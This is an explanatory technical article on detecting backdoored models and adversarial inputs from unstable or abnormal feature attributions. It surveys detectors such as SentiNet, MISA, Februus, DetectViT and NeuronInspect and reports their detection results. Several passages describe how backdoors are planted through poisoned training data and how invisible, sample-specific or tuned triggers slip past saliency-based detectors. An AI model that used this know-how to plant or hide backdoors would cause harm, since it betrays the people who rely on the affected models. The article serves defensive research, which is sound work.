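# Detecting backdoors and anomalous inputs from unstable explanations

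## Attribution methods, backdoors and the meanings of an unstable explanation

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of a model's input, that estimates how much each part contributed to a single output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. For a sentence, the parts are words or fragments of words. Developers mostly use attributions for debugging. For example, the developer of a model that screens PDF files for malware has some reason to trust it if the highest scores fall on embedded scripts, but probably not if they fall on the paper size.

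Since the late 2010s, a smaller line of research has used the same scores to detect backdoors and anomalous inputs. The idea is that when a model produces an output for an unusual reason, the explanation may look unusual too, even if the output looks fine. What counts as an unusual explanation is not settled. In some experiments, the abnormal explanation shifts more than a normal one when the input changes slightly. In others it barely shifts, so a detector that relies on large shifts will miss it.

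### What there is to detect

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that classifies stop signs correctly unless one has a particular QR code stuck on it, in which case it classifies the sign as a minimum-speed sign. A backdoored model satisfies $f(x) = y$ on a clean input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $f(x + \Delta) = \phi(y)$ once the attacker adds the trigger $\Delta$, where $\phi(y)$ is the wrong label the attacker chose.

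An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a small fraction of the training data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment that added a black-and-white pattern, three pixels by three, to the corner of 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes) and changed those images' labels. The trained model then mislabelled nearly every image with the pattern, but its accuracy on clean images did not drop, so ordinary accuracy testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Attackers can also use malicious training code or edit the model's weights directly, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences.

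An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly, at the time of use, so that an otherwise sound model errs. The attacker does not tamper with the model itself. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023), a review of explanation methods in computer security, shows a picture of a bird that a classifier labels a cat after changes too small for a person to notice. Formally, the attacker searches for an $x^*$ that gets a different label from the original input $x$, with no pixel changed by more than a small bound $\epsilon$, often 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

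Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. It can occur without an attacker. For example, a hospital might train a model on X-rays from one scanner and later buy another whose images have a different contrast, and the model then makes more errors.

### How the methods compute their scores

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for the class of interest, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input's features. The plain gradient is

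$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score would change if feature $i$ changed by a tiny amount. Many saliency maps show its absolute value. Gradient times input multiplies this by the feature's actual value,

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and so estimates how much the feature, at its present size, adds to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. One returns 1.05 times the stake and the other 10 times. The gradient ranks the second far higher, as it should for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. But an investor with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second owes \$105,000 of the final capital to the first and only \$10,000 to the second.

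Both formulas go wrong where the score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey of these methods, use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so both methods rate the feature as nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, which stands for "nothing there" and is often an all-black image:

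$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

It measures each feature's share of the change in score between baseline and input, and the shares add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Grad-CAM works on image networks built from convolutional layers, which turn a picture into a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over the grid's $Z$ cells and keeps the positive part of the sum:

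$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The result shows which regions of the image support the class. It is blurry because software stretches a small grid over the full image.

Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It replaces feature $i$ with a reference value, commonly zero, to get $x_{(i)}$, and measures the drop in score, $\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{(i)})$. The variant that covers a whole patch of pixels is called occlusion. An image with a covered patch may be unlike anything in the training data, and the drop then partly reflects how unusual the altered image is.

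Shapley values extend the same idea to every combination of features. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, measured from the score when none are. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average amount that feature $i$ adds when the features arrive one at a time in random order. An exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, so anyone working with images has to approximate.

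### A model with four features

In a linear model with weights (1, 2, 1, 8) whose fourth feature is the trigger, the clean input (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 4 and the triggered input (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 12.

The choice of attribution method decides whether a detector has any signal. Gradient times input gives (1, 2, 1, 0) for the clean input and (1, 2, 1, 8) for the triggered one. This is a strong signal, since two thirds of the triggered score sits on a single feature. The plain gradient gives (1, 2, 1, 8) for both inputs, because the gradient of a linear model is just its weights. A detector that compares plain gradients therefore can't distinguish the two inputs, although someone inspecting the model itself might find the weight of 8 suspicious.

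With a baseline of zero, the other methods give the same scores as gradient times input in this example. Ancona and colleagues prove this for integrated gradients and leave-one-out on any linear model, and Shapley values match because the fourth feature adds the same amount whichever features came before it. The scores from integrated gradients depend on the baseline, though. If the baseline contains the trigger, as in (0, 0, 0, 1), integrated gradients gives the fourth feature −8 on the clean input and 0 on the triggered one. Something similar can happen with real images. If a model's input codes black as zero, gradient times input gives a trigger made of black pixels a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

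Real networks are not linear, and in them the plain gradient can work better than integrated gradients. When Bhusal and colleagues compared clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images by how widely the attribution scores spread, the plain gradient separated the two groups and integrated gradients did not. Attributions in a deep network also mark a trigger less clearly than they do in this example.

### Four comparisons under one name

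Papers in this field speak of unstable, inconsistent or disagreeing explanations, and they can mean at least four different measurements.

**The same input with noise added.** The detector computes an attribution, adds a little random noise $\eta$ to the input, computes the attribution again and measures the change:

$$\delta = \lVert \phi(x + \eta) - \phi(x) \rVert_1.$$

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) defines attribution sensitivity as how much an input's attributions, computed with integrated gradients, change under noise. Attributions for adversarial images changed more than those for clean images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but less on CIFAR-10.

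The four-feature model can be made to do both by keeping the first three terms and changing only how the score depends on the trigger. The table gives the fourth feature's integrated gradients attribution, with a baseline of zero, before and after adding noise of +0.1 to that feature.

| Fourth term of the model | Clean | Clean + noise | Triggered | Triggered + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8x_4$ (the original) | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |
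| $16\max(0,\ x_4 - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9.6 |
| $8\min(1,\ 2x_4)$ | 0 | 1.6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models give the same scores and attributions on the two original inputs. In the original model, noise changes the clean and triggered attributions equally, so sensitivity to noise doesn't distinguish the two inputs, even though the attribution identifies the trigger. The triggered attribution is the unstable one if the trigger must cross a threshold, but the stable one if the model's response levels off once the trigger is present. A defender who has never seen the trigger cannot know in advance which of these models a real backdoor resembles, because that is an empirical question.

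Noise can also change the model's prediction, and that alone may shift the attribution. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect network intrusions, handles this by adding noise to nine traffic statistics, scaled to 1% of their usual spread, and keeping only the altered copies that get the same label with similar confidence.

**Many inputs to one model.** This comparison tests whether attributions vary from input to input as much as they should. If the four-feature model receives a thousand triggered inputs whose first three features differ, the fourth feature still gets a score of 8 every time, which makes the explanations abnormally alike. This similarity depends on the attacker using the same pattern on every input, which Abad and colleagues call a static trigger. A dynamic trigger changes with each input, so the scores may not repeat.

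Bhusal and colleagues ran seven explanation methods on one sequence of ten computer log events that a model had flagged as anomalous. Three methods, including the plain gradient, ranked the first event highest. Integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) ranked a different event highest. A security expert with more than ten years' experience thought the first event should not have been in the explanation at all.

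Such conflicts can arise even when nothing is wrong with the model or the input. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature ½ with a baseline of (0, 0) and gives (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). Leave-one-out gives (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline and other settings. A detector of this kind therefore has to be calibrated to how much its methods disagree on ordinary inputs before it can treat any disagreement as suspicious.

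*DetectViT* (2026) compares parts of the model instead of separate methods. These parts are attention heads, the parallel units in a transformer that each weight the regions of an image. A patch trigger draws the heads to the same region, so they agree more than usual, which can reveal the trigger. This signal failed completely against a trigger blended faintly into the image. A different measure of how unevenly the heads concentrate caught 96% of those inputs while wrongly flagging 3% of clean ones.

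A defender can collect a trusted set, a small number of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and measure how far a new input's explanation lies from theirs. Abad and colleagues describe access to such clean data as a standard assumption in the literature. Because this method uses only distance, the defender doesn't have to assume that an attack makes explanations more stable or less stable. The drawback is that harmless but unfamiliar inputs can look like attacks.

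The terms do not correspond neatly to these measurements. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses "feature disagreement" for the spread of scores within a single attribution, which does not involve a second explanation.

### What a detector judges, and how to score it

Detectors also differ in the unit they evaluate. An input-level detector runs alongside a deployed model and decides whether to accept each new input; *TED++* (2025) likens this to a firewall. A model-level detector gives one verdict on a whole model, ideally before deployment, and may never have a triggered input to work with. Other detectors examine a batch of data, either to find poisoned examples in a training set or to compare recent inputs with older ones. A batch is the natural unit for detecting distribution shift, because one odd X-ray is little evidence of a new scanner. In text, the unit can be a single word.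 *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) contrasts the defence ONION, which looks for suspicious words, with BBCaL, which judges the whole input. Results for different units are not directly comparable. A model-level detector that errs once in a hundred verdicts may be very useful, but an input-level detector with the same error rate would raise frequent false alarms on a busy service.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the backdoor produces the attacker's chosen output. According to Popovic and colleagues, most attacks aim for more than 95%. The rate measures the backdoor's performance, not the detector's, but it matters when testing detectors because a triggered input that fails to activate the backdoor does no harm and may well have a normal explanation.

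A detector's false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, and its true positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs that it catches. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.982 for a trusted-set detector on one common type of adversarial image and 0.880 on another.

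A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be close to useless at the thresholds people would use. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 against the CW attack. On one network the AUROC was 0.98, and the detector caught 82.2% of the adversarial images at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. On another network the AUROC was 0.82, but the detector caught only 6.8% at the same nominal rate.

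An AUROC well below 0.5 is a different kind of failure, because the score still separates anomalous inputs from normal ones but ranks them in the wrong order. The same experiments included an older detector that flags an image when noise changes the model's prediction too little. Against one attack on MNIST, its AUROC was 0.92 when the attacker's changes were small and 0.11 when they were large. Reversing the rule would have raised the 0.11 to 0.89 but lowered the 0.92 to 0.08.

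## Finding a trigger in the saliency map of one image

The direction of the signal is easiest to predict when the trigger is a small patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The attacker wants the sticker to work on any image, so the model has to learn to give it more weight than anything else in the picture. A triggered image therefore tends to have a more concentrated saliency map than a normal one. Its explanation is also more stable, because the same small region still determines the output when the rest of the picture changes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *BackdoorIDS* that the backdoored models they examined gave almost no attention to the ordinary content of a triggered image.

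Concentration alone is weak evidence of a trigger, though. In the four-feature model with weights (1, 2, 1, 8), the triggered input (1, 1, 1, 1) gets two thirds of its score from the trigger. The clean input (0, 1, 0, 0) gets its entire score from the second feature, so a detector that measured only concentration would flag the clean input first. Similarly, the saliency map of a clean photograph of a small bird in an empty sky can be concentrated on the bird.

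The two features affect other inputs differently. Suppose the model outputs the attacker's label whenever the score exceeds 10. Copying the trigger into the clean input (1, 1, 1, 0) raises its score from 4 to 12 and changes the label. Copying the second feature into another input adds at most 2 to its score.

### Trying the region on other images

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector on this test. It handles each incoming image as follows:

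1. It cuts the image into segments and runs the model on each. Apart from the class predicted for the whole image, it keeps the two classes that the model predicts most confidently.
2. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and cuts out every part above 15% of the map's maximum. On a photograph of a face with a trigger in the corner, this region may include the face, so SentiNet also computes maps for the two other classes and subtracts them.
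3. It pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many take on the suspect label. A large region can change labels simply by covering the object, so SentiNet also pastes random noise in the same shape and records the model's average confidence.
4. It compares both numbers with those for clean inputs. A trigger changes most labels, while noise of the same shape leaves the model confident. SentiNet fits a curve along the edge of the clean results and flags inputs that fall too far beyond it.

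The defender needs access to the model's gradients and a trusted set of about 100 images, but no example of a trigger. Chou and colleagues tested two backdoored networks and one without a backdoor, which they attacked with adversarial patches, printed patterns that can fool even an untampered model. The detection rates below count only the images that fooled the model.

| Attack | Caught | False positive rate |
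|---|---|---|
| Square trigger, face recognition | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower sticker, stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch, ImageNet photographs | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch, video of a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The method does poorly on stop signs, flagging more than one normal sign in eight. Chou and colleagues think this is because the Grad-CAM map is coarse. The network's grid had only 12 by 12 cells, so the cut-out region probably included parts of the sign along with the flower.

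They estimate that the method takes about 2.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car. Most of that time is spent on segmentation. The estimate assumes a faster final step than the one they ran, which took another 2.5 seconds.

*MISA* (Kiourti, Li et al., 2021) keeps the pasting test but changes how the detector finds the region. It computes approximate Shapley values and passes them to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples without seeing abnormal ones. If these fall outside the boundary, MISA extracts the features whose Shapley values exceed the mean by more than two standard deviations. It pastes these features onto 100 clean images with other labels and flags the input if at least half switch to the suspect label. If it finds nothing in the pixels, it repeats the procedure using the internal values of the network's intermediate layers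 as features. The defender again needs access to the model's internals and a small trusted dataset.

Kiourti and colleagues tested MISA on 376 networks with fixed triggers. On MNIST, it caught 90.8% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It caught more on the other datasets, but with much higher false positive rates: 98.6% caught on CIFAR-10 (15.0% false positives), 99.3% on German traffic signs (18.7%) and 97.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing (27.7%). The overall AUROC was 0.96. MISA took 93 to 290 milliseconds per image, about 91 times as long as the network took to classify it.

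MISA relies mostly on its pasting test. At the chosen setting, the support vector machine flagged about 70% of clean images, and the pasting test then cleared most of them. When Kiourti and colleagues removed the support vector machine on 23 traffic-sign networks, the detection rate rose from 97.8% to 99.4% and the false positive rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. Checking for abnormal attributions therefore helped somewhat by reducing false positives, but the attributions were mainly useful for showing which part of the image to cut out.

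Cutting matters because blending the whole suspect image with other images is unreliable. STRIP, an earlier detector, does this and flags the image if the prediction stays unusually steady. On the traffic signs, it caught only 26% of images with fixed triggers, although with almost no false positives. Blending can make the trigger too faint, for instance where it overlaps a white area of the other image. For some triggers placed over the main object, predictions varied more for triggered images than for clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on.

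### Removing the region from every image

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) treats every image as if it had a trigger, rather than deciding which ones do, because a self-driving car cannot refuse to read a suspicious sign. It computes a Grad-CAM map, paints a neutral colour over the most salient region and uses a generative model to fill that region with plausible content. The classifier sees only the repaired image. Painting over the region without repairing it reduced accuracy by as much as 10%.

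The defender needs the model's gradients, unlabelled clean images to train the generative model, and a labelled test set to choose how much to remove. Doan and colleagues removed as much as they could while keeping the accuracy loss on that set below 2%.

Februus doesn't flag inputs, so it has no detection or false positive rate. The nearest equivalents are the attack success rate that remains and the accuracy lost on clean images. On CIFAR-10, two traffic sign datasets and a face dataset, attack success fell from 100% to at most 0.25%, and clean accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points. Attack success fell less, from 98% to 15%, for a backdoor that responded to the trigger only on certain people's faces.

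The whole process took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Doan and colleagues give 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the same task, roughly nine times the figure Chou and colleagues reported. The speed advantage is large on either figure, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Where the map misses the trigger

These results depend heavily on the trigger being small, compact and away from the main object. Kiourti and colleagues measured this by comparing detection from pixel attributions with detection from intermediate layers, using images only about 30 pixels wide.

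| Trigger | Caught from pixels | Caught from intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Pattern spread over separate pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Instagram-style colour filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0% | 98.8% |

A colour filter changes every pixel, so there is no region to cut out. A patch in the centre is hard to distinguish from the object, which has high scores in clean images too. Using intermediate layers recovers most of the lost detections, but the false positive rate on networks without a backdoor rose from 2.8% to 14.7%.

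Large patches cause a different problem for SentiNet. When the pasted region covers much of the test image, noise in the same shape also hides the object and lowers the model's confidence, so the trigger looks like a harmless large object. Chou and colleagues found that partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image could escape detection while fooling the model 90% of the time. Februus still blocked a trigger covering a quarter of a traffic sign, but this required filling in so much of the image that accuracy fell to 80.6%.

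Li, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* that saliency defences assume the trigger is compact and big enough to appear on the map, and that it is the same on every image. Their attack violates both assumptions. A neural network hides a short string in each image as faint noise that covers the whole image and differs from one image to the next. Even if a defender could cut out such a trigger, pasting it onto another image might not activate the backdoor. The later invisible-trigger attacks in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) and *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) also produced Grad-CAM maps that looked like those of clean images.

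A visible patch can escape detection too. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested SentiNet on triggers whose pixels the attacker had tuned to make the attack more effective. SentiNet missed between 37% and 99.7% of the triggered images, depending on the setting, because Grad-CAM could not locate the trigger accurately. It was much better at detecting images with untuned triggers.

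*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) found a similar failure with an ordinary square patch. The attacker never shows the patch during training, but adjusts the poisoned images so that the network represents them much like images with the patch. These poisoned images look like correctly labelled members of the target class. In convolutional networks, the brightest part of the saliency map missed the patch even when the attack succeeded, but in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, the map highlighted the patch sharply.

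The difference also appeared in a simple defence that covers the most salient spot with a black square. On the transformer ViT-Base, attack success fell from 61.4% to 16.4%, and overall accuracy from 79.0% to 76.9%. On the convolutional network ResNet-50, attack success rose slightly, from 34.8% to 37.2%, and accuracy dropped by ten points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture because Subramanya and colleagues used different saliency methods for the two kinds of network. They also assumed that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size.

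Normal images with one dominant small object cause the opposite error. For example, after Februus treated images from the Belgian traffic sign set, accuracy was 95.6% on clean images and 97.0% on triggered ones, probably because the most salient region is the sticker in a triggered image but part of the sign in a clean one. SentiNet's pasting test avoids this error for many such objects, since a small picture of a bird rarely makes a model classify other photographs as birds. However, Chou and colleagues note that a large enough picture of a real toaster makes a model output "toaster" just as an adversarial patch does, and they ask what should then count as an attack.

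### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors have mostly moved away from Grad-CAM. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still recommends methods like SentiNet and Februus, but as one of several layers of defense. The recent methods most similar to these deal with adversarial patches. For example, *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) replaces the single saliency cut-off with many, applied to the activity of the network's first layer.

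For transformers, researchers often use attention weights instead. These show where a part of the network takes information from, but not how much that information changed the output, so they are not attributions. The network computes them anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses them to filter poisoned examples out of training data for models that handle images and text. Its method, BYE, looks for attention that has collapsed onto a small region. *TCAP* (2026) points out that this works for patches but is less sensitive to triggers spread across the image, and looks at how attention differs between heads.

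*DetectViT*, from November 2026, applies a comparison between heads to each incoming image. Let $a^{(h)}$ be the shares of attention that head $h$ gives to the image's $N$ squares, adding up to 1. For a layer with $H$ heads, the detector computes

$$c = \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}}\sum_{h<h'} \frac{a^{(h)}\cdot a^{(h')}}{\lVert a^{(h)}\rVert\,\lVert a^{(h')}\rVert}, \qquad v = \operatorname{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} a^{(h)}_i \log a^{(h)}_i\Big).$$

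The first number, $c$, is the average similarity between pairs of heads. The second, $v$, measures how unequally the heads concentrate their attention. DetectViT takes the largest value of each across the layers and flags the image if either exceeds its threshold.

An abnormal image can make the heads agree too much or differ too much. With two heads and four squares, for example, a clean image might give attention (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), so $c = 0.31$ and $v = 0$. A patch that pulls both heads to the first square raises $c$ to 1 and leaves $v$ at 0. A faint pattern over the whole image might leave one head at (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the other at (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Then $c$ is only 0.52, but $v$ rises to 0.37.

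BackdoorIDS uses no attention weights at test time and no clean data. It covers the image with more and more masked squares, in random order, and records the embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents the picture. A clean image's embedding drifts gradually. A triggered image's embedding hardly moves until the masks disable the trigger, and then it jumps. BackdoorIDS flags an image whose embeddings form more than one cluster. The signal is thus excess stability followed by a sudden change. The same research group built both detectors and compared them on four attacks:

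| Attack | Trigger | DetectViT: caught / false positives | BackdoorIDS: caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | patch | 100% / 1.6% | 80.8% / 9.7% |
| TrojViT | several patches | 90.8% / 5.9% | 5.0% / 10.8% |
| BadCLIP | patch | 100% / 0.2% | 93.2% / 16.9% |
| BadVision | faint, whole image | 96.0% / 3.0% | 96.0% / 16.0% |

BackdoorIDS fails on TrojViT because that attack alters the final classification layer but barely changes the embeddings. DetectViT is also faster. It takes 12 to 23 milliseconds per image, including the network's ordinary computation, while BackdoorIDS takes 0.17 to 3.3 seconds.

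DetectViT needs a trusted set of 64 to 128 clean images, which may come from an unrelated collection. It sets each threshold three standard deviations above the mean for those images. If the scores followed a bell curve and the trusted images were typical, each threshold would wrongly flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images. In practice the rate depended on the collection. For the model attacked with TrojViT, it was 3.7% with 128 pictures of flowers and 20.3% with 64 pictures of food. The method also requires a transformer with a summary token, a position that gathers information from the whole image. It can't detect backdoors that respond to a natural feature of the scene.

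Other defenses are designed for models whose internals the defender cannot see. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes sliding a small picture of a familiar object across the image and recording how confidently the model detects it at each position, which amounts to building a saliency map from the model's outputs alone. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) present in *Beyond Small Patches*, removes and repairs suspicious regions as Februus does, but without using gradients. It divides the image into regions with a separate segmentation model, replaces one region at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. It then repairs all the regions whose replacement changed the prediction. Removing a normal object can also change the prediction, so TRIM leaves alone any region larger than a quarter of the image.

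On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut average attack success from 97.9% to 3.8%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%, a much larger loss than Doan and colleagues reported for Februus. These tests used 3×3-pixel triggers even for the blended attack, so the result may not apply to a faint pattern covering the whole image. Repairing one region takes about 6 seconds with a diffusion model or 0.02 seconds with a simpler method. TRIM was weakest against triggers that adapt to each image, reducing attack success only from 98.1% to 16.3%.

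## Recognising a backdoored model without its trigger

SentiNet, Februus and similar defences cannot detect a backdoor until a triggered image arrives. A company that downloads a classifier from a model-sharing site would rather know about a backdoor before then. It has the model and perhaps a trusted set of clean images, but no example of the trigger, and it needs to decide whether the model as a whole is backdoored.

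Attribution methods that clearly mark the trigger in a triggered image can be useless for this task. In the four-feature model, gradient times input gives no sign of the trigger on clean inputs, while the plain gradient gives the trigger feature a score of 8.

The defender also has to explain the right class. If a clean photograph shows a stop sign, a map for the class "stop sign" will probably highlight the sign, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The backdoor changes which features the model uses as evidence for the attacker's target class. Since the defender doesn't know which class that is, detectors for this task compute an explanation for every class, including those the model did not predict.

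### The class whose heat map hardly changes

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, compared the heat maps of a model's output classes and looked for the odd one out. For each class, their detector takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels of a clean image. It removes the final softmax step, which makes each class's output depend on all the others, and discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The resulting map $M$ shows what would raise the score for that class. The detector then computes three numbers:

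$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \lVert M \rVert_1, \qquad f_{\text{smooth}} = \lVert \nabla^2 M \rVert_1, \qquad f_{\text{persistent}} = \lVert T(M_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(M_k) \rVert_1.$$

The first adds up the values in the map, so it is small when little of the picture is highlighted. The second measures abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so it is small when the highlighted area is smooth. The third uses the maps of one class for $k$ different clean images. $T$ turns each map into plain black and white, and $\oplus$ is "exclusive or". With two images, $f_{\text{persistent}}$ counts the pixels highlighted in one map but not in the other. With more, it counts the pixels highlighted in an odd number of maps. $k$ should therefore be even, because with an odd $k$ a pixel highlighted in every map would count as a difference.

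All three numbers tend to be small for the attacker's target class, so the suspicious class is the one whose explanation varies too little from image to image. The pixels that would raise an ordinary class's score depend on what is already in the picture, whereas the same small area would raise the target class's score in almost any picture. This contrast appears only in a nonlinear network. In the four-feature model the gradient never changes, so every class would look perfectly persistent.

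NeuronInspect adds the three numbers with fixed weights to get one score $f_c$ per class, and computes an anomaly index:

$$a_c = \frac{|f_c - \operatorname{median}(f)|}{\operatorname{median}_j\, |f_j - \operatorname{median}(f)|}.$$

The method flags a class whose score is below the median and whose index exceeds 2. Suppose five classes score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 4. The median is 11 and the typical deviation from it is 1. The last class is 7 below the median, so its index is 7 / 1 = 7 and the method flags it.

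On MNIST, the target class had an index of 3.64 for a one-pixel trigger and at least 6.05 for triggers of 2×2 to 4×4 pixels. On German traffic signs, Huang and colleagues varied the trigger's pattern, position and size to make 20 backdoored configurations. NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20, with indices between 3.04 and 4.03. Huang and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, an older detector. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. It flagged only the target class in 11 of the 20 configurations and flagged no class in the four with the largest triggers. NeuronInspect was about ten times faster, at 54 seconds per traffic-sign model.

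Persistence contributed most to detection. On one of the traffic-sign models, the combined index was 4.03. Sparseness alone gave 1.73 and smoothness alone 1.36, both below the threshold. Persistence alone gave 2.9, but it also wrongly flagged two clean classes.

Huang and colleagues list only one clean model per dataset, so their experiments don't establish the false positive rate. The clean model's highest index was 1.34 on traffic signs and 1.77 on MNIST, which is not far below the threshold.

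NeuronInspect did much worse in an independent test. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a software library for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, reports results for it against eight attacks, with ten backdoored models per attack. The target class's average index stayed below 2 for every attack, ranging from 0.41 to 1.28. Neural Cleanse averaged more than 2 on six of the eight. The choice of weights may be one reason for NeuronInspect's low scores. Huang and colleagues gave persistence the same weight as smoothness on MNIST but ten times the weight of smoothness on traffic signs, and a defender with a new dataset and no known backdoor has little basis for choosing the weights.

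### Exciting a few suspect neurons

Instead of pixels, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, computed attributions for the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer. For a neuron $z$ and a class $k$, they average over a set $X$ of clean images:

$$\alpha_k(z) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \operatorname{Attr}\big(f(x), k, z\big).$$

$\operatorname{Attr}$ is integrated gradients or gradient times activation. The attribution is counterfactual because it measures how much the neuron contributes to class $k$ even when the model predicts another class. A neuron that contributes strongly to the same wrong class across many images may encode the trigger.

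This works only if the trigger's neurons are somewhat active on clean images. Suppose the features of the four-feature model are neurons, and the label changes when the score exceeds 10. On the clean input (1, 1, 1, 0), gradient times activation gives the fourth neuron an attribution of 0 and ranks it last. If that neuron also responds to something ordinary, so that the clean input is (1, 1, 1, 0.5), its attribution is 4 and it ranks first. Sikka and colleagues found neurons like this in backdoored networks, which responded both to the trigger and to normal features of the target class.

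The detector next raises the top-ranked neurons, a few at a time, to twice the highest activation in the layer, and records the model's accuracy on clean images after each step. In the example, raising the fourth neuron to 2 increases the score from 8 to 20 and changes the label. In a backdoored network, accuracy tends to collapse after a few neurons are raised, whereas in a clean one it declines more gradually. The detector therefore selects neurons because their attributions are consistent across images, but judges the model by how unstable its predictions are when those neurons change.

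Each class gives one accuracy curve. A small neural network converts each curve into a list of features, takes the maximum of each feature across the classes, and outputs a score for the whole model. Taking the maximum lets the same detector handle models with different numbers of classes. Sikka and colleagues trained it on 80% of each collection of models labelled as clean or backdoored, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%.

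Three of the four collections came from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Its models classify artificial traffic signs placed over photographs of roads. The table gives AUROC for the version that uses integrated gradients and a transformer to process the curves. Cassandra, one of the two methods used for comparison, searches for a single noise pattern that makes a model misclassify many images, then uses that pattern to predict whether the model has a backdoor.

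| Collection | Models | Counterfactual attributions | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI Round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI Round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

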